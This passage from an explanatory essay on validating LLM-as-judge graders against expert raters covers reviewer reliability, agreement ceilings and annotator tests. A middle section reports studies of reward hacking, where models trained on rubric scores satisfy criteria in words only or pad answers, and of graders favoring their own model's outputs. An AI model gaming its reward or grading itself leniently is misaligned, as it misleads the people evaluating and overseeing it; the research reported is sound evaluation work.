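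NIH grant reviewers agreed even less. In Forscher, Cox and colleagues' *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (2019), 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 grant proposals, so about 26 people scored each one. Three reviewers' combined scores for overall impact had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. The most reliable criterion was the quality of the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting past grants and publications, which is easy to do consistently but may be a poor way to judge the proposed research.

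Elizabeth Pier's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported in 2018 that NIH reviewers showed no agreement about the quality of the same applications. But NIH had eventually funded every application in the study, so range restriction could explain much of this. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee demonstrate the effect in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, using 72 applications to a different biomedical program, each with three reviewers. They estimated a single reviewer's reliability at 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the method. When they kept only the applications with the best scores, some of the estimates fell to zero. Forscher and colleagues' proposals had also all eventually won funding, though NIH had rejected the original versions of half of them.

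Across the four Norwegian funders, the ICC for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. These figures all come from judgments of whole papers and proposals, so they are a better guide to overall ratings of AI answers than to rubric items that ask whether an answer mentions a particular measurement.

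### Error, strictness and scientific view

A low agreement coefficient doesn't show why graders disagree. One physicist may have missed a sentence that another noticed. One may take off three points for a missing citation where another takes off one. Or both may have read the answer carefully and applied the same standards, but disagree about whether magnetic fluctuations can bind electrons. More careful reading would prevent the first kind of disagreement and adjusting the scores would correct for the second, but neither would settle the disagreement about physics.

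Graders can rescore some answers later, without seeing their old scores, to show how much of their disagreement is stable. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024), 83 experienced reviewers scored short summaries of grant proposals twice, two weeks apart. The ICCs between the two occasions averaged 0.52 for a summary with no weaknesses and between 0.31 and 0.47 for versions with weaknesses.

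Each of these ICCs compares different reviewers' scores for the same text, so it estimates how much of their disagreement remained after two weeks. Roughly half to 70% of it did not. Carelessness doesn't explain all of this change, because a reviewer torn between a 2 and a 3 may reasonably choose differently on another day. The estimates are rough, with fewer than 31 reviewers for each version that had weaknesses. The second form also described the scores in words without the numbers.

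Researchers can correct for strictness by estimating each grader's leniency from the shared answers, as in the previous section, and subtracting it from that grader's scores. They should also check whether graders differ in how heavily they punish faults. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that individual reviewers in Pier's study were consistent with themselves but differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score. Subtracting one number per grader would not fully correct this, since a grader who punishes faults heavily may be as generous as anyone to a faultless answer. Schmaling and Gallo's results fit this pattern. About 55% of reviewers gave the summary without weaknesses the same overall score, compared with 29 to 39% for the versions with weaknesses.

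The effect of reviewers' strictness varies from panel to panel. It accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the medical school's scores, but seems to have mattered much less in the Norwegian reviews. When Hesselberg and colleagues rescaled each reviewer's scores to remove differences in leniency, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. They also found that stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, but this is weaker evidence about strictness. They measured each score's distance from the application's average and ignored its direction, so a reviewer who was always a point too generous would look the same as one who was always a point too harsh.

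Training can help graders use a scale more consistently with one another. *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015) found that a short video improved agreement among 75 public health professors scoring descriptions of proposals. But Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review of ten controlled trials of reviewer training that found no clear evidence of an effective method.

If graders disagree because of their scientific views, their scores should depend on which side an answer takes. Suppose supporters and skeptics of a quantum critical point give these average scores to two groups of answers that are equally well argued:

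| | Answers in favor | Answers against | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Skeptics | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Both groups | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The skeptics are one point stricter overall. Adjusting for that changes the supporters' scores to 7.5 and 5.5 and the skeptics' to 5.5 and 7.5, so each side still scores its own conclusion two points higher. The combined averages are identical, so they don't show the division. Researchers can detect it only if they record the graders' positions before grading starts and include answers on both sides.

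### What discussion changes

Researchers can also let graders exchange reasons and then grade again. A grader who overlooked a flaw will often change the score once a colleague points it out, but one with a different view of the physics probably won't. After the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the people in charge of disputed papers the other committee's reviews, and received responses for only about half of those papers. In 48% of responses, the respondents called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some of the disputes arose because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

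Discussion also puts pressure on people to agree. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recruited 42 experienced reviewers for four panels modeled on NIH meetings. Each panel considered the same pool of 25 cancer research applications. Carnes and Pier's slides report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha. Before discussion, alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between the panels' final scores. Reviewers within each panel had converged, but the panels agreed with one another no more than they would by chance.

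The procedure encouraged this, because the assigned reviewers announced their revised scores aloud and other members were expected to stay within that range or say that they were departing from it. Panels also discussed only the better half of their applications, and this restricted range probably lowered the agreement between panels. Still, the 0.67 alone would have made the scores look far more reliable than they were. Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion did not improve reliability.

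Graders should submit scores before they talk, regrade in private afterwards, and give a reason for each change. Researchers can then accept corrections of fact, such as "I missed the second experiment", and keep the original scores alongside the new ones. If they need a single number, they can often average the independent scores without holding a meeting. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) studied 24,897 applications for European research funding and found that the average of three reviewers' scores was very closely associated with the score they later agreed on.

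If supporters and skeptics were forced to agree, every grade in the table above would become 6.5. Readers could no longer see that a panel of supporters would have ranked the answers in the opposite order from a panel of skeptics. If a later experiment settled the physics question, nobody could check which group had graded better.

### Answers with more than one defensible grade

A single grader may also consider two different grades reasonable. A form that allows only one choice hides this. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking graders for a "response set" of every option they consider reasonable. Its model separates real differences in how people interpret a grading task from lapses of attention and from the effect of having to choose one option.

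How undecided experts choose between grades can reverse a panel's verdict. Suppose 30% of experts think an answer clearly passes, 10% think it clearly fails, and 60% think either grade is defensible. If four fifths of the undecided experts pass it, the answer gets 30 + 48 = 78% passes. If only one fifth do, it gets 30 + 12 = 42%. The majority verdict changes even though no expert's opinion of the answer has changed. With response sets, where experts mark every grade they consider defensible, 90% accept a pass and 70% accept a fail in both cases.

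This also affects anyone who uses expert grades to choose an automated grader, because a model may look wrong for choosing the other defensible option. Noise in the experts' grades also limits how closely any model can match them. The paper's final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Choosing an automated grader by its agreement with forced choices sometimes led to one that performed as much as 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets.

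A simpler version adds a third option to the form, which graders must choose whenever both pass and fail are reasonable. Either method could let graders avoid hard decisions, so researchers should ask for a reason whenever someone accepts both grades. In the split over the critical-point answer, if the skeptic failed the answer's conclusion but accepted that a pass was defensible, the disagreement with the supporter would be much smaller than it looked from the original scores.

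## Testing an automated grader on criteria that experts wrote

Agreement between experts also shows how much to expect of an automated grader. If two physicists using the same rubric agree with a kappa of 0.6, a language model that agrees with each of them at 0.6 does about as well as a third physicist would. If the physicists agreed at 0.9, a model at 0.6 would be much less reliable than they are.

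To test a model as a grader, researchers have several experts score the same responses with the same rubric, without seeing the model's scores. The model scores those responses with exactly the prompt it will have in the real evaluation. The researchers then use the same statistic to calculate the model's average agreement with individual experts and the average agreement between pairs of experts. A common mistake is to measure the model's agreement with the experts' majority verdict and compare that with the agreement between individual experts. A majority verdict is less noisy than one expert's, so it is easier to agree with.

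An automated grader can agree with experts on most individual responses and still rank the systems incorrectly. Suppose experts pass 60 of 100 answers from system A and 55 of 100 from system B. The grader gives the same verdicts, except that it also passes ten of B's answers that the experts failed. It agrees with the experts on 95% of the answers but puts B ahead, 65 to 60. If it had instead made five such errors on each system, agreement would still be 95%, but A would lead. Researchers therefore need to report item-level and system-level agreement separately.

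Researchers testing a grader should also report the average difference between its scores and the experts', because correlations don't measure it. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), a study of AI advice on growing rice, a panel of language models scored every criterion 1.42 to 2.27 points higher on a seven-point scale than crop scientists did. The two groups still ranked successive versions of the advice in much the same order. Those models could help choose the best version, but not decide whether it reached a pass mark set by the scientists.

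Each figure needs a confidence interval, usually from bootstrapping. The bootstrap should resample whole questions instead of single rubric verdicts, since one misread answer may lead to several wrong verdicts. For system-level agreement, the number of systems matters as well as the number of answers, because a correlation across ten systems has only ten data points even if each system answered a thousand questions.

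### Why a perfect grader falls short of 1

One expert's score contains noise that no grader can predict. Write the score as *X* = *T* + *E*, where *T* is the average score that all such experts would give the response and *E* is this expert's departure from it. The reliability *r* is the variance of *T* divided by the variance of *X*. A perfect grader would give *T* every time. If *E* is unrelated to *T*, the covariance of *T* and *X* is just the variance of *T*, so the grader's correlation with the expert is

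var(*T*) / (sd(*T*) × sd(*X*)) = sd(*T*) / sd(*X*) = √*r*

Two experts with independent noise correlate with each other at only *r*, which is lower than √*r* unless they agree perfectly or not at all. The ceiling rises if the grader's target is the average of several experts:

| Reliability of one expert | Two experts with each other | Perfect grader with one expert | Perfect grader with the average of five |
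|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The first row uses the average reliability of a journal reviewer. A grader that correlated at 0.5 with single reviewers would be close to the ceiling, although the figure looks mediocre, and it would agree with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with one another.

That could simply mean it was less noisy than the reviewers, with no more insight than their average opinion. In the earlier example of three physicists who had missed the later work on s-wave pairing, *T* was wrong for every answer. A model that graded by the same outdated view would have reached the ceiling, while one that graded by the later work would have scored very poorly.

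Artiles and colleagues' comparison of research reports fits this explanation. If the participants had one shared view of each pair of reports, and each independently voted with it 70% of the time, two participants would agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, as they did in the study. A grader that always gave the shared view would match 70% of votes, close to the model's 68%.

The √*r* ceiling assumes that the grader's errors are unrelated to the expert's noise. If researchers put one expert's past grades in the prompt as examples, the model may reproduce that expert's habits, and its correlation with that expert's grades may exceed the ceiling. Researchers should therefore test the grader against a different expert's grades.

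### The alternative annotator test

Researchers still have to decide how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs scores from at least three people, usually on 50 to 100 responses.

The researchers leave out one expert and ask, for each response, whether the model or that expert comes closer to the remaining experts. For categories, closeness is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same verdict. For numerical scores, it is the typical distance from their scores. Let *ρ*_f be the share of responses on which the model does at least as well as the expert, and *ρ*_h the share on which the expert does at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both. The model beats this expert if a paired *t*-test shows that

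*ρ*_f > *ρ*_h − *ε*

The margin *ε* accounts for the cost of human grading. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. They repeat the comparison with each expert left out in turn and correct for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the experts.

Suppose that over 100 responses the left-out expert is closer to the others on 20, the model is closer on 16, and they tie on 64. Then *ρ*_h is 0.84 and *ρ*_f is 0.80. With a margin of 0.2, the *t*-statistic is −2.7 and the p-value is about 0.005, so the test counts the model as beating the expert, although the expert did slightly better. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.16 and the model fails. Passing therefore means that the model is not much worse than an expert. The margin is most generous when the comparison is with experts, because their time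 costs the most. This is sensible for saving money, but anyone who needs a grader as good as an expert should set a smaller margin and collect more responses.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten sets of human judgments. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results for individual criteria were more mixed. When scoring photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on color but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. A grader of scientific answers could similarly pass on facts and fail on inference, so researchers should test each kind of criterion separately.

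Calderon and colleagues also prove that a grader would do best on their test by always giving the majority verdict, or the mean when the scores are numbers. The test rewards a model for predicting the panel's judgment, whether or not that judgment is right.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to panels whose members don't all grade the same responses, as long as each response has at least three human scores. A program draws three of those scores for each response, replaces one at random with the model's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. It repeats this on many resampled sets of responses. By default, the model passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by no more than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples. For example, if the experts' alpha is 0.6, the mixed panel's can fall as low as 0.56.

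With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and task. Every model passed at judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed at judging persuasiveness. One task used photographs with known labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's verdicts against the models' accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because the permitted loss grows with disagreement. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

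Another of their simulations, closer to a contested question, divided the human graders into a larger and a smaller group with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. On a panel with eight supporters of a quantum critical point and four skeptics, the test could approve a grader that consistently sides with the supporters. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group, which requires at least three graders from each group on every answer.

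### Professional advice in law and finance

Agreement figures for rubric grading are easiest to interpret in Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, because they compare the model and the experts in the same way. They had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with between 10 and 30 criteria each. For 101 of the tasks, two experts and several language models marked whether responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion. These are the average results against the experts:

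| Grader | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

F1 for "met" is twice the number of criteria both graders marked as met, divided by the total number of "met" marks they gave. Macro F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met". OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly ahead of the second expert on kappa and slightly behind on macro F1. Akyürek and colleagues treated the model and the expert as equal and chose o4-mini because it was cheap.

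The paper reports no confidence intervals. The tasks average 17.6 criteria, so the sample has roughly 3,500 verdicts from each grader. If those verdicts were independent, a kappa of 0.60 would have a margin of error of about 0.03, twice the gap between o4-mini's kappa and the second expert's. Verdicts on the same response aren't independent, so the real margin is probably wider. The sample is still large enough to show that o4-mini was not drastically worse than an expert at this task.

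The grading task was narrow because the rules required each criterion to cover a single point, contain everything needed to grade it, and be objective enough that most readers would agree on whether a response met it. One example criterion takes off points if the response discusses Section 355 of the US tax code, which is irrelevant to the question. A professional had already made the harder judgment that the section was irrelevant, so a grader only has to check whether the response discusses it. Even with these rules, the kappa between the two experts was only 0.59.

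### Checking proposed scientific laws

The highest agreement comes from a benchmark in which much of the grading resembles checking against an answer key. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to find formulas that describe scientific data. GPT-5.4-mini graded the formulas and could run code to test them. For "validity", it checked requirements taken from the scientific literature, such as whether a quantity stays positive or rises steadily. One formula fitted the data from a nuclear physics problem well but failed because it contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. For "structure", the grader compared a formula with the hidden equation that had generated the data. GPT-4.1 gave a third score for whether a model could write down the published formula from memory.

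Five experts regraded 135 items for each score without knowing the automated grade or which model had produced the answer. Huang and colleagues drew equal numbers of items from nine models and spread them across high and low grades. This spread ensures the sample includes enough bad answers, but agreement on the whole benchmark could differ.

They compared the automated grades with the experts' majority verdicts, or with the median where there was no majority. Kappa was 0.77 to 0.84, and they report that each figure fell within the range for pairs of experts. This is the uneven comparison described earlier. A rough correction is to treat kappa as a correlation and the majority as an average. If one expert's grades have reliability *r* and the five experts' pooled grades have reliability *r*₅, the grades of an equally good sixth expert should correlate with the pooled grades at √(*r* × *r*₅).

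| Score | Typical pair of experts | Automated grader with pooled grades | A sixth expert with pooled grades (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.87 | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Structure | 0.84 | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Memorization | 0.76 | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 0.85 |

By this estimate, the grader did worse than another expert would have on validity and probably a little worse on structure, but the memorization sample is too small to tell. Huang and colleagues also report a fairer comparison, in which the grader's kappa with single experts was 0.66 to 0.88 and the kappa between experts was 0.62 to 0.91. But those ranges combine all three scores, so they can't show the shortfall on validity. The grader is still good, since its structure grades were within one level of the experts' on a five-level scale for 98.5% of the items.

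### Planning chemical experiments

Grading gets harder when the grading model has to judge whether an idea would work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) let ten AI models run up to five simulated experiments to find out which of 20 mechanisms was driving a chemical reaction. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded each model's written reasoning from 0 to 2 on each of four steps. Kuroki and colleagues averaged the two grades, leaving out any that a model had given its own reasoning.

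Two researchers with chemistry expertise independently graded 60 traces on two of the steps. "Predictive reasoning" is whether the trace says how the results would differ from one mechanism to another. "Experiment design" is whether the proposed experiment tests the difference that the trace has identified. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, with 95% confidence intervals:

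| | Two experts | Automated grade and first expert | Automated grade and second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, single traces | 0.65 (0.45 to 0.81) | 0.59 (0.36 to 0.76) | 0.72 (0.55 to 0.85) |
| Prediction, ranking of models | 0.94 (0.76 to 1.00) | 0.86 (0.46 to 0.99) | 0.92 (0.63 to 1.00) |
| Design, single traces | 0.73 (0.51 to 0.90) | 0.41 (0.14 to 0.63) | 0.54 (0.30 to 0.71) |
| Design, ranking of models | 0.60 (−0.26 to 0.91) | 0.58 (−0.12 to 0.88) | 0.82 (0.54 to 0.97) |

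The automated grade did about as well as an expert on prediction, but on design it did worse on single traces. The difference is clearer when its correlation with the expert grades is compared with the highest a perfect grader could reach, which is limited by how reliable the expert grades are. On prediction, where reliability is 0.65, that ceiling is 0.81, and the automated grade averaged 0.66, or about four fifths of it. On design the ceiling is 0.85, and the automated grade averaged 0.47, a little over half.

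One of the printed examples suggests why. Both traces listed the same plausible mechanisms. One proposed cutting the reaction's supply of starting material, which should slow it under one mechanism but not under two of the others. The other proposed adding some of the reaction's product, which had little to do with the difference the experiment was meant to test. A grader has to work out the chemistry of both plans to see that the first is better, whereas grading the predictions mostly requires checking whether they are specific.

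The interval for the two chemists' agreement on how the models rank on design runs from −0.26 to 0.91, so they might rank the models almost identically or slightly in reverse. Ten models with six traces each are too few to determine which, or to show whether the automated ranking is as good as an expert's. The sample also contained no trace that both automated graders had given a 0 for design, so it is unknown whether they can recognize a very bad plan.

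Agreement also varies with the type of criterion in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), where three experts judged each of 100 samples. Language models matched the experts' majority preference 78 to 84% of the time on which response better addressed the requirements, but only 50 to 66% on which was more clearly executed. On single rubric items, the models were stricter than the experts, so automated graders aren't always more lenient than experts.

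None of these studies tested a grader on criteria like "draws a conclusion no stronger than the evidence allows" for a question on which the experts disagreed. Success on narrower criteria is weak evidence that a model could grade such a criterion.

### Meeting criteria in words only

A grader that passes one of these tests can still do badly later, when it grades models that have been trained on its scores. Developers now use rubrics in training as well as in testing. An automated grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the grader regularly gives high scores to a certain kind of bad answer, training can make the model produce more of them.

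In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested automated graders on medical and scientific questions. They trained a small Qwen model using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the grades with a panel of three leading models. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. Among the criteria that the weak grader newly marked as met during training, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65% in medicine and from 63 to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, that share stayed between 15 and 28%.

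The panel consisted of language models, so it may have missed errors that experts would catch. But the growth in rejected criteria shows why agreement on one set of responses may not last. Researchers should repeat the validation on answers from each new generation of models, especially any trained with a similar grader.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort 53,447 of the wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the answer had met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer had only implied or not supported. In the other 29%, the answer made a different point or was only on the right topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

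One item in the cuprate rubric is "reports the specific heat peak, with material and doping". A lenient grader might pass an answer that gives the peak and the material but no doping, one that says only that "thermodynamic measurements support a critical point", or one that discusses specific heat without mentioning a peak. Splitting the item into separate criteria for the peak, material and doping would help with the first error. To test for the other two errors, researchers can write answers that almost meet the criterion, have experts confirm that they fail, and count how many the grader passes.

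A better grader doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model's coverage score rose by five points after rubric training, while its appropriateness score, on criteria not used in training, fell by 28. The same grader gave both scores. The trained model wrote four times as much as before, and its answer to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar split with their stronger grader. Models grading with the rubric preferred the trained version, while models grading without it preferred the original, which was more accurate and concise.

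Visible effort can also earn undeserved points. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained with rubric scores on mathematics problems kept rewriting and rechecking its steps in 48.1% of its attempts, often without finishing. The failure was easy to see because those problems had answer keys, but on an open-ended question a grader might mistake the same habit for thoroughness.

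### Favoring its own answers

Some automated graders are more lenient toward answers from their own model or its relatives, as when GPT-5 grades GPT-5 in FrontierScience. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether this happens even with narrow yes-or-no criteria, such as "no commas", that leave little room for personal taste. Twelve models judged whether answers met such criteria and whether programs would pass particular tests. A computer could check both, so the correct verdicts were known.

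They calculated how often each grader wrongly passed criteria that an answer had failed. They then divided each grader's rate for its own answers by its rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no favoritism. On the programs, most graders had ratios significantly above 1. GPT-5's was 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. A grader can therefore be accurate overall and still strongly favor one system, because nearly all of its few errors can benefit that system. On simple instructions, the ratios were much closer to 1, and only two were significantly above it.

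The cause may be a repeated mistake rather than favoritism. A model that wrote a faulty program because it misread the problem may misread it again when grading, which affects the scores in the same way as favoritism would.

Self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points on medical criteria that physicians had written. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a group of other models, while two Llama models graded their own answers more harshly than others'. Using the majority verdict of five models from different companies reduced self-preference on the simple instructions but did not remove it.

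Experts' grades allow a direct test of whether an automated grader favors answers from its own model family. Suppose it scores its own family's answers 0.3 points higher than the experts do, and other models' answers 0.1 points higher. General leniency accounts for 0.1 points, and the other 0.2 is self-preference. This method also accounts for any real difference in quality, because the experts' grades reflect it too.

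Kuroki and colleagues looked for self-preference by comparing their two graders. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 graded its own traces 0.038 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7 did, and Claude graded its own traces 0.006 points higher than GPT-5.4 did. Both differences are tiny, but the two graders could share a preference that this comparison would miss. The chemists' grades could in principle reveal a shared preference, but they covered only six traces from each of these models. Automated and human grades for a single trace typically differed by about half a point, so the average difference over six traces has a standard error of about 0.2 points, about five times the larger of the two differences between the graders.

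## Testing an automated grader on novelty and overall merit

To grade an idea's novelty, a grader has to know what other researchers have already done, decide how much any overlap matters, and turn that judgment into a score or a preference. A rubric item such as whether an answer reports a specific heat peak is simpler to grade, because the grader can point to the sentence that reports it. Developers of idea-generating systems often use language models to judge novelty because specialists don't have time to read thousands of ideas.

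### Scientists rating ideas drawn from their own papers

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of automated scores with specialists' own. The researchers invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to rate AI-generated hypotheses. A language model extracted the puzzle behind each paper, its background, and the authors' own hypotheses. Then 26 other models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Each scientist rated five of these, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible, for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt them. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

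Three models rated ideas with the same rubric and scale: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, and o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension. Their ratings came closest on the probability of being true. Adding the scientist's own hypotheses to the prompt, so that the model could imitate that person's outlook, helped in most settings but not significantly for Deep Research. All three models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

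The models' scores clustered in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. When Bao and colleagues encouraged them to give extreme scores, the standard deviation rose by only 0.33 points. Clustering makes ties more likely, which causes problems when researchers use the scores to compare ideas. In pairs of ideas that one scientist had rated differently for novelty, Deep Research gave the higher score to the scientist's choice 43% of the time. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, but ties counted as errors. A grader that gave equal scores to a fifth of the pairs and was right about 54% of the rest would also get 43%. Deep Research may therefore have been barely able to tell the ideas apart, rather than preferring the ones the scientist rated lower.

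### What the scientists' ratings reward

The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own hypotheses, rating them as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. They also preferred safe ideas. In Bao and colleagues' statistical model, an extra point for probability of being true raised a scientist's willingness to adopt an idea by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas, although they did not rate the ideas' quality lower.

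Some of this may reflect the author's knowledge instead of bias. The author has usually tested the original hypothesis already, and if it held up, the author is right to rate a similar one as more likely to be true. The author is also right to call the similar hypothesis less novel, having thought of the idea first. A grader given only the puzzle and the background lacks both pieces of information and loses marks as a result.

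A paper's author is a sensible rater because few people know its topic better. But the author also has a stake, because the AI's ideas compete with a hypothesis the author has published. And with only one rating per idea, nobody can measure how noisy the ratings are. If these scientists were as reliable as the average journal reviewer, the ceiling described earlier would limit even a perfect grader to a correlation of 0.58, so 0.35 would be poor but not disastrous. Having two more specialists in the same topic rate a few hundred ideas would show how much of an author's score is noise and how much is personal taste.

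### Training a grader on the ratings

Bao and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences. The model learned to give each idea a score *s*, with the probability that a scientist prefers idea A to idea B set to

1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ))

An extra term in the training pushed the two scores further apart when the scientist's ratings were further apart. On unseen biology ideas, the trained model matched the scientist's preference 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. The best existing model of human preferences matched it 49 to 55% of the time across the three dimensions and all the fields. So a small model can learn a pattern in the ratings, and noise can't be the only reason the prompted models did badly.

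For comparison, Bao and colleagues calculated how often conference reviewers agree about which of two papers is better, and found 61% agreement across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. This figure isn't directly comparable with the trained model's, so it doesn't show that the model agrees with scientists better than their colleagues do. The conference reviewers judged whole papers, and different people reviewed the two papers in a pair, so differences in strictness could reverse the order. In the model's test, the same scientist had rated both ideas.

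A model trained on these ratings also learns the raters' preferences. If biologists prefer probable ideas to surprising ones, a grader trained to imitate their willingness to adopt ideas will score probable ideas higher, and a developer who uses it to select ideas will end up with a list with few surprising ones.

### Published research questions against generated ones

A research idea includes a method, whose feasibility is hard to judge from a written description, so *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested graders on research questions alone. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, has 1,434 questions that language models reconstructed from 746 well-cited computer science papers. Other models read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five new questions. Two automated graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then scored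 all the questions on three aspects of novelty.

The scoring method favored the generated questions because it compared the published question with the highest scorer of the five. If a grader scored at random with no ties, that highest scorer would beat the published question five times in six (83%). A high win rate for the generated questions is therefore weak evidence that a grader's scores reflect their merit.

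Two experts then made blind comparisons for 50 of these cases, judging only which question was less obvious. The generated questions came from GPT-5.5. These are the shares of the 50 cases that each grader decided each way:

| | Published question | GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

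The two experts gave the same verdict in 60% of cases, and the two automated graders did so in 52%. Agreement between an expert and an automated grader was 22 to 40%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is 0.21 for the experts, 0.09 for the automated graders, and 0.03 to 0.06 for the mixed pairs when calculated from these figures. The 22% agreement is therefore almost entirely due to the expert and the automated grader having opposite overall preferences. No two graders, human or automated, agreed much on which questions were exceptions to the general pattern, and with 50 cases even the experts' kappa of 0.21 could be due to chance.

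The experts had their own advantage because they might recognize a published question, since these came from papers among the most cited in their subfields.

The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow, amounting to small changes to one of the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues then had the automated graders score how closely each question stuck to its sources. On this measure, the graders favored the published question in 82% and 90% of cases. Their choices matched Expert 1's verdicts on obviousness 72 to 76% of the time and Expert 2's 46 to 50% of the time, which the paper calls strong alignment. Yet always choosing the published question would have matched the experts 78% and 56% of the time, better than either grader. Scoring narrowness reversed the graders' overall preference, which is useful for catching shallow questions, but it did not help them identify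 cases where an expert preferred the generated question.

### How a few words can change the verdict

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) report in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* that a grader's wording matters as much as its criteria. They took their labels from peer reviews of submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 searched the reviews for passages that praised or disputed a paper's originality, and a human annotator agreed with its results in 47 of 50 cases.

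A paper counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, the conference accepted it, and its average rating was in the top tenth for its research area. A paper counted as less novel if it met the opposite conditions. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, a summary by Ai2, the research institute behind the study, reports 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones. These labels are fairly strong, but they mix novelty with overall quality because the novel papers also had the best ratings. The test also excludes every paper on which reviewers disagreed, so it should be easier than real use.

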